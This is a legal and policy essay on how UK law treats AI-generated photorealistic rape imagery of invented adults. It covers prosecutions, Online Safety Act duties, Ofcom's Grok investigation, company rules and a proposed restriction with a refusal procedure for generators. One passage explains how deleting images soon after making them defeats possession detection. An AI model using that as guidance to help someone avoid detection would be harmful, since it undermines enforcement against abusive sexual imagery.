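The joke would not have helped Holland as much if the clip had shown a staged rape. If an actress had made the same remark to the camera after the scene, viewers would have known she had been acting but would still have thought she was a real person. The defence could have argued only that the act no longer looked realistic.

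Holland still faced a charge over the other clip, which lasted six seconds and appeared to show an injury to a man's genitals. He pleaded guilty in March 2010 on his lawyers' advice, then learned that he might go to prison. Backlash put him in touch with Jackman, and the judge allowed him to withdraw the plea. He planned to call experts to testify that the clip was a tasteless joke and not pornography, but in August the CPS offered no evidence.

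By then he had lost his job and all contact with his daughter, and Corvid reports that people had beaten him up more than once. If Backlash had not intervened, a court would have sentenced him without a jury deciding whether the clip was illegal. The Register saw signs in its case database that other defendants were pleading guilty because their lawyers did not understand the new law.

### Simon Walsh and the Stafford trial

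In 2012 the CPS prosecuted Simon Walsh, a barrister and former aide to Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, over five photographs of consensual acts at a private party for men. The acts were legal, but prosecutors said they were likely to cause serious injury. Walsh had been at the party but had not taken part in the photographed acts, so the participant defence was technically not open to him.

A surgeon told the jury that people could perform the acts safely, and on 8 August the jury acquitted him on all five counts. Index on Censorship reports that the jurors took 90 minutes, and that he had already lost his jobs because of the prosecution. In *Prosecuting the possession of extreme pornography*, Rackley and McGlynn (2013) called the case a misuse of the law, although they wanted Parliament to extend it to images of rape.

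The jury did not have to give reasons, and it may have decided that the photographs were not pornographic or obscene. But the surgeon's evidence shows how an act can look more dangerous than it is. Walsh could argue this because the injury category depends partly on what an act is likely to do to a person's body. Someone who possesses a staged or generated rape scene has no equivalent argument, because the rape category depends only on what the image portrays.

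The CPS still maintained that Walsh's photographs were extreme, but Jackman believes public sympathy for Walsh led it to revise its guidance. The CPS now tells prosecutors that a serious-injury case is generally not worth bringing without an aggravating factor, such as wide circulation, clear evidence that someone exploited the people shown, or a relevant history of bad behaviour. Prosecuting over a very small number of images is also less likely to be in the public interest, and a senior prosecutor must approve the decision.

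The guidance sets no such threshold for rape pornography. If it did, a person of good character who generated one picture and showed it to nobody would rarely face prosecution.

In January 2011, a jury at Stafford Crown Court unanimously acquitted a man who admitted deliberately downloading staged pictures of a knife attack and a drowning. A defence expert had said the pictures looked like stills from a 1970s horror film. If the jurors agreed, the artificial look of the pictures may have led them to acquit. Someone who possessed a similar scene made with a good image generator would not have that advantage.

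### AI-generated images and the November 2026 offences

None of these cases involved an AI-generated image of an adult. The police data that McGlynn and Bows collected end in March 2017, years before the public could generate photorealistic images. The ministry's 2025 figures do not separate generated images from photographs, so they could include prosecutions over generated images.

A news search in early December 2026 found no reports of charges under the offences that took effect on 6 November. Police can take much longer than a month to examine a device and prepare a case.

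### Images made and deleted at home

Chance discovery works best against people who keep their illegal pictures. If a man generates one every evening and permanently deletes it after ten minutes, he possesses an illegal picture for about 0.7% of the year. Police who seize his computer at a random moment will almost certainly not find one.

A user who deletes a picture can still be prosecuted for having knowingly kept it. Fragments on his computer or records held by an online service might prove the offence. But the prosecution would have to prove past possession, as *Okoro* defines it, and what the image looked like, which would be difficult if only his written request survived. If specialists recover a file that he could no longer open, he probably does not possess it now, but the file could be good evidence that he once did.

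A possession offence would therefore mostly catch people who build up collections, forget about old files or attract police attention for another reason. A person could be convicted for keeping one picture, while another who generated and deleted thousands escaped. Even when police find generated images, they have good reason to prioritise recordings of real assaults.

The ban might still influence people who want to obey the law, or give companies a reason to refuse requests for such images. A refusal would work even if the police never saw the user's computer.

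## Users, publishers and generators: whom a restriction could bind

A generated image of a rape may involve a developer who trains and releases a model, a company that runs it as a service, a user who requests and keeps the picture, and possibly someone who posts it on a website. Under British law, the user faces the greatest criminal risk and the developer almost none.

### Users who make and keep an image

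Section 63 applies to a user who keeps a photorealistic rape scene, even if it shows no real person. Asking for the picture is not a separate offence, unlike asking for a sexual deepfake of a woman who has not agreed to the request.

A user could still face prosecution for a request that the service refuses. English law punishes attempts to commit offences of this kind, and a prosecutor could argue that someone who sends a detailed request has gone beyond preparing and has tried to possess the image. The defence could answer that nobody knows what a generator will return, so the user may not have intended to get an image that met every condition of section 63.

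### People and sites that publish an image

A person who sends or posts the image risks prosecution under the Obscene Publications Act 1959. Since 2019, CPS guidance has discouraged prosecution of material that shows lawful, consensual acts to an adult audience, but a rape scene does not fit that description. Unlike section 63, the 1959 Act provides a defence where publication is justified "for the public good", in the interests of science, literature, art or learning. The Act can also apply when a website is based abroad, as in *Perrin* (2002), where the Court of Appeal upheld a London resident's conviction over an obscene page on such a site.

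Websites where users post content have further duties under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act lists section 63 as a priority offence, which makes extreme pornography "priority illegal content". According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a provider must:

- assess the risk of illegal content on its service;
- take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content;
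- reduce the risk that people will use the service to commit priority offences; and
- keep the time such content stays up to a minimum, and remove it swiftly on learning of it.

These duties took effect in March 2025. A provider that breaks them can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can order payment companies to withdraw from a site or internet providers to block it.

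This applies whether or not the image shows a real person, because an image is illegal content if possessing it would be an offence. In its May 2026 reminder about sleep content, Ofcom told pornography sites to take down illegal content once they become aware of it.

Since 29 June 2026, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report from the person shown or someone acting for them. Nobody can make that report about a generated rape scene showing a woman who does not exist, so the 48-hour deadline does not apply and platforms must only remove the scene swiftly.

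The 2026 Act also requires ministers to review how websites check that people in pornography are adults and have consented to its publication, and allows them to make such checks compulsory. A site can't obtain consent from an invented performer, so unless the rules provide for generated images, it would have to reject them all or accept the uploader's word that nobody in them is real. Anyone uploading a recording of an assault could then also claim that nobody in it is real.

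### Holding online pornography to BBFC standards

Baroness Bertin's proposal to hold pornography websites to the BBFC's standard for discs has a precedent. Since December 2014, video-on-demand services based in the UK have had to leave out anything the BBFC has refused to classify or would probably refuse.

Parliament considered a wider rule in 2017. The original Digital Economy Bill would have let a regulator act against pornography sites for carrying anything the BBFC would refuse to classify. The government narrowed this to extreme pornography before the Bill passed, and abandoned the scheme in 2019 without bringing it into force.

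Bertin's proposal would greatly extend controls on fictional material, because the BBFC's test does not depend on realism. An obviously drawn rape comic is outside section 63, but an animated version would fail the BBFC's test. A website could easily apply that test to generated images, since it would not need to know how they were made. The website would also remove much material that nobody could mistake for a recording of an assault.

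### Services that generate an image

A company that runs an image generator creates the picture and sends it to the user. Under the 1959 Act, transmitting an obscene image electronically to one person is publication, so the company might be a publisher each time its software returns a rape scene. It would have a defence if it proved that it had not examined the image and had no reasonable cause to suspect that publishing it would be an offence. A general-purpose service that tries to block such scenes could probably prove this, but a service that advertises them could not.

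The company may also possess the images on its servers. Section 63 has protections for internet companies that carry or store material for others, but these suit a web host better than a generator because they cover information that a user provides. The user of a generator provides a request, from which the company's software makes the picture.

A third possibility is the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it an offence to assist a crime while believing that someone will commit it. A company that knowingly supplies illegal images to British users is assisting the crime of possessing them. A vague awareness that some users might misuse a general tool should not be enough to make a company liable.

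Companies have also been easier to convict since 29 June 2026. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the scope of their authority, the company commits it too. A director who knowingly set up a service to sell obscene images could therefore make the company guilty of publishing them.

These arguments all rely on laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes. The Online Safety Act looks more relevant but has a large gap. It regulates search services and services where users share content with each other. In March 2026, the ministers Hanson and Levitt acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act applied unevenly to generative AI. Its duties on illegal content do not cover a service that draws only on its own model and has no sharing feature.

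*Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, adds that a chatbot is outside the Act only if it does not generate pornography. A service that publishes its own pornography comes under a separate part of the Act, which requires it to keep children out. Ofcom (2026) reported fining an AI "nudification" site, which makes fake nude pictures of real people, for lacking robust age checks. A stand-alone generator that produces rape scenes must therefore check users' ages, but the Act does not require it to refuse to make such pictures for adults. If it adds a public gallery where users can post their results, the duties on illegal content apply to what they post.

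### The 2026 offences on AI tools

Parliament created two offences in 2026 aimed at the tools themselves. The first covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a tool "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, including a program or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years. The government's factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets offenders who optimise models to produce such images, for instance by training them on abuse images. In August 2026 the official text of the Act still marked this offence as not in force.

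The second offence, in force since 29 June 2026, covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a generator of fake intimate images "of a person". Possessing one is not an offence. A court asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the tool to generate such images. The defendant can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it to make images of someone without that person's consent. The maximum sentence is three years.

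| | Abuse images of children | Fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Is possessing the tool an offence? | Yes | No |
| How the law identifies a tool | Made or adapted for creating such images | A reasonable person would think someone made or supplied it for that use |
| Defence of taking reasonable steps to prevent misuse | No | Yes |
| Must the tool depict real people? | No | Almost certainly |
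| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |

Whether the second offence could cover a generator of wholly fictional rape scenes depends on the words "of a person". The Sexual Offences Act 2003, which contains the offence, has a general rule that an image of a person includes an image of an imaginary person. If that rule applied, the offence would cover every generator of nude pictures. But the 2026 Act adds the offence to a list of sections in the rule, next to the sections on deepfakes. The listed sections are almost certainly exceptions to the rule, because the deepfake offences depend on the consent of the person shown, which an imaginary person cannot give. The reasonable-steps defence also refers to the person's consent.

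The government describes the offence in the same way. Police guidance in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) concerns "nudification tools", which people use on pictures of real people.

Neither offence therefore covers a tool that makes images of sexual violence between invented adults. If the tool can also put a real woman's face into the scene, its supplier may commit the second offence unless they block uploaded photographs and requests that name real people, or take other steps that a court accepts as reasonable. A company that took these steps could continue to sell photorealistic rape scenes without breaking either law.

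### The power to regulate AI services

On 18 March 2026, the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists a new chatbot offence in the Act, but this appears to be a mistake. The Act's provisions on AI services contain no such offence, and the government's overarching factsheet mentions only a power to make regulations.

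That power has been in force since the Act passed. It lets ministers extend the duties on illegal content to any internet service that can generate content with AI, including services based abroad. It could therefore cover generated images of adults who do not exist. Ministers could require a service to assess the risk that it will produce such images and to take proportionate steps against that risk, and could let Ofcom fine the service.

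Nothing changes for these services until ministers make regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. The Act requires ministers to report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament.

### Developers who release models

The power covers an "internet service". Someone who downloads a model and runs it on a home computer is not using one, so the regulations could not require the software to block any request. A website that offers models for download but does not run them also seems to be outside the definition, because it cannot generate content itself.

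The older laws pose little risk to the developer. A model normally contains no particular picture, so it is hard to call it an extreme pornographic image or an obscene article. The 2007 Act applies only if the developer believes that somebody will commit an offence with their help. A person who adapts a model to produce photorealistic rape scenes and advertises it to British users may well believe this, but the developer of the underlying general-purpose model probably does not.

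Developers who want to make a model safer have to try to make illegal images to find out whether it will produce them. Ministers can now create a defence for this testing, which could cover the Obscene Publications Act as well as section 63, and they can attach conditions and charge fees for authorisation. The defence can also cover strangulation pornography, but the list of offences omits the two other pornography offences of 2026, so ministers would have to add those before authorising tests for such images.

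### The companies' own rules

Most large AI companies ban more than the law requires. The table is based on rules they published between December 2024 and January 2026, and they revise these rules often.

| Company | Rule on fictional non-consensual sex between adults | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned, along with erotica in general | Creative, scientific, historical, news and other suitable contexts |
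| Google | Covered by a ban on sexually explicit content | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic value |
| Midjourney | Covered by a ban on adult content and gore | None stated for art |
| Stability AI | Covered by a ban on sexually explicit content, including sexual violence | None stated for art |
| xAI | No specific ban, although its policy barred pornographic likenesses of real people | Not needed |

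Four of the five exclude pornography altogether, so they do not need to decide whether a scene looks real or whether a character consents. This is simpler than section 63 but much broader, since it covers drawings and consensual sex. OpenAI and Google allow exceptions based on the purpose or value of the work. Section 63 has no general exception for art, although its sexual-arousal test leaves some art outside the offence.

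xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, took the opposite approach. Instructions for Grok that the company had published, and that journalists reported in January 2026, placed no restrictions on fictional sexual content about adults, even with dark or violent themes. Such an instruction permits images that it is a crime to possess in Britain.

Written rules are also hard to enforce once people have downloaded a model. Stability AI lets people download some of its models, and it cannot see what they do with them on their own computers. It can threaten to enforce its licence, but it would first have to find the user who broke it.

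### The Grok investigation

Ofcom's investigation of the social network X is the best test so far of how a British regulator deals with an image generator. People were using the Grok account on X to create and share pictures of real people undressed, and sexualised images of children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it four days to explain itself. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. Three days later X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

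That was quick, although the public outcry may have contributed as much as the threat of a fine. But The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when users said those people had not consented.

The legal process has been much slower. By 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had made no provisional finding. It had discovered that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography without proving their age, and X had fixed this. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

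Ofcom could investigate X because users share content on it. In January, however, it was still assessing whether xAI, Grok's developer, raised issues under the Act by providing Grok itself. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Ofcom acknowledged that it lacked sufficient powers to act against the nudification tool. It would have had even less power to act if Grok had made the same pictures in a private app with no way of sharing them.

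Fictional rape scenes would probably be harder to police in this way. Complaints from people whose photographs Grok had altered drew attention to the service, but an image of an invented woman depicts no real person who could complain. Unless users share such images publicly, a regulator would have to test the service or demand its records to learn that it was producing them.

### A draft restriction

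A restriction on generated images does not have to copy all of section 63. The draft below binds people who publish such images and companies that generate them for others. It does not apply to adults who keep a fictional picture to themselves, because the police rarely discover private possession and the evidence that it causes harm is weak.

> A person must not knowingly publish a prohibited image. A person who provides an image generator to others must take all reasonable steps to prevent it from producing one. An AI-generated image is prohibited if:
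>
> 1. the image, and the way someone requested or published it, show that it is meant solely or mainly for sexual arousal;
> 2. it explicitly portrays rape or other non-consensual penetrative sexual activity; and
> 3. it could pass for a photograph or film, disregarding any statement about how it was made.

Existing laws on children and on recognisable real people would continue to apply. The table shows where each part of the draft comes from.

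| Element | British model | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Section 63 | Drop for wholly generated images, if the owner proves that the image is one |
| Publication | 2026 pornography offences | Copy: giving the image to another person by any means |
| Duty on generators | Reasonable-steps defence in the fake intimate image offence | Copy the standard, but make it a duty |
| Sexual purpose | Section 63 | Copy, and add the request and the manner of publication as evidence |
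| Prohibited act | Scottish offence | Copy the shorter wording |
| Portrayed non-consent | English and Scottish rules | Add a rule: words can clarify what the image shows but cannot replace it |
| Realism | Realism requirement and real-person test | Replace both with one question about the whole image |
| Obscenity | Section 63 | Drop |
| Participant defence | Section 66 | Drop, because nobody takes part in a generated scene |
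| Public good | Obscene Publications Act | Copy as a defence |
| Classified works | Section 64 | Copy |
| Testing and checking | 2026 testing power | Copy, and add routine safety checks |

Section 63 would still apply to recorded and staged images, so an owner who claimed that a film was generated would have to prove it. Someone who had downloaded a generated picture might be unable to prove how it was made, but could avoid the risk by not keeping it.

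A single test of realism would remove several of the difficulties in section 63. A jury would not have to decide separately whether the people and the act look real, and a printed label would make no difference. Dropping the obscenity element would remove a judgement that software cannot sensibly make and that rarely changes the result.

The duty on generators is the most debatable part. If an adult may keep a fictional picture, it seems inconsistent to stop a company from making it for him. The best reply is that a company can supply such pictures to millions of people and cannot control where they go afterwards. Investigators may also have to distinguish each photorealistic scene the service releases from a real assault. Having to refuse a request loses a company some business, which is a lighter burden than the prison sentence a user could face for possession.

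People who enjoy rape fantasies, including women who imagine themselves as the victim, would also lose access to some material. Under the draft, they could still use written stories, drawings and whatever they can generate on their own computers. Legislators who think the case for cultural harm is weak could drop the duty on generators and keep only the rule on publication.

Sanctions should reflect these differences. A regulator could fine a company that fails to take reasonable steps to block prohibited images, without treating every image it misses as a breach. For individuals who publish such images, the maximum sentence should be well below the five years available under the 1959 Act, because no real person appears in them.

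### Five cases

In each case below, the image comes from an image generator and shows only invented adults.

| Case | Possession under section 63 | Draft restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic rape scene made for arousal | Illegal | The service must try to prevent it, and publishing it is illegal |
| The same scene with a visible "AI-generated" label | Uncertain | The same as without the label |
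| Obviously drawn comic | Legal | Not covered |
| Film-maker's storyboard | Legal if not mainly for arousal | Not covered |
| Survivor's artwork | Legal if not mainly for arousal | Not covered |

The photorealistic scene is the central case. An online service should refuse a user who asks for it. A user who makes it at home with a downloaded model and shows nobody commits no offence under the draft, but sending it to a friend counts as publishing it.

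A labelled scene has the same effect as an unlabelled one on a viewer who is aroused by the picture, and anyone can crop the label off. A company should still label its output, but it could not use the label to justify supplying the scene.

**The drawn comic** cannot pass for a photograph, however brutal it is, so the draft would not cover it. Someone who distributes it could still face a charge under the Obscene Publications Act, and most of the companies in the earlier table would refuse to make it. People who object to such images on cultural or moral grounds will think the draft too narrow.

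**The storyboard** is a set of lifelike frames that a director uses to plan a rape scene in a drama. The director does not want to arouse anyone, so the draft does not apply. But anybody can claim to be a director. The service can usually avoid judging that claim by supplying non-explicit frames to anyone who asks, because a storyboard has to show where the actors and the camera will be and seldom needs visible penetration. A director who needs an explicit frame might have to show evidence of the production or draw it themselves.

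**The survivor's artwork** is a harder case because the explicit detail may be essential to the work. Suppose a woman generates a lifelike picture of an assault like the one she suffered, with invented faces, for an exhibition about how courts treat victims. The picture does not meet the first condition of the draft, and the public-good defence would protect the gallery. But an automatic filter may refuse her request as an explicit rape scene, without taking its purpose into account. Having her account treated as pornography could distress her, and a service should let her ask a person to reconsider. If she uses the face of the man who attacked her, the picture shows a real person and the laws on intimate images may apply.

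Her picture could also end up on a pornography site. The copy might still count as art under section 63, but under the draft, guilt also depends on how someone published it. The site's owner could be guilty of publishing the same picture that the gallery displayed lawfully.

### Applying the draft before an image exists

A jury looks at a finished picture, but a service has to decide what to do when it has only a request. It could ask these questions in order:

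1. Does the request involve a child or a recognisable real person? If so, other laws apply.
2. Does it call for explicit penetration? If not, the service can go ahead and check the result.
3. Do the request, the earlier conversation and any uploaded pictures call for a scene without consent?
4. Would the result look like a photograph or film? If the user has not chosen a style, the service should assume its usual one.
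5. Is there good evidence of a purpose other than arousal?

The service should refuse if the answers to the second, third and fourth questions are yes and the answer to the fifth is no. It could instead offer a drawn version or a non-explicit scene, if its own rules allow either.

Checking requests is not enough, because a generator may add violence that nobody asked for or leave out violence that somebody did. The service should therefore inspect the finished picture before the user sees it. The second check can also rescue innocent requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 seek a prohibited image. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

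| | Prohibited requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the first check | 950 | 9,990 |
| Still flagged after a second check of the picture | about 903 | about 100 |

If the service refused everything that the first check flagged, more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. If it instead generated the flagged pictures privately and checked them just as accurately, only about one refusal in ten would be a mistake, although it would miss slightly more prohibited requests. The improvement would be this large only if the two checks made unrelated errors. In practice, both might misread the same medical illustration or painting, which would make the improvement smaller.

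The second check creates a legal risk under the present law. The service must make a picture before inspecting it, so it may briefly possess an extreme pornographic image and would then have to rely on the legitimate-reason defence. The draft's exception for routine safety checks would remove that risk, as long as the service deletes the rejected picture and never shows it to the user.
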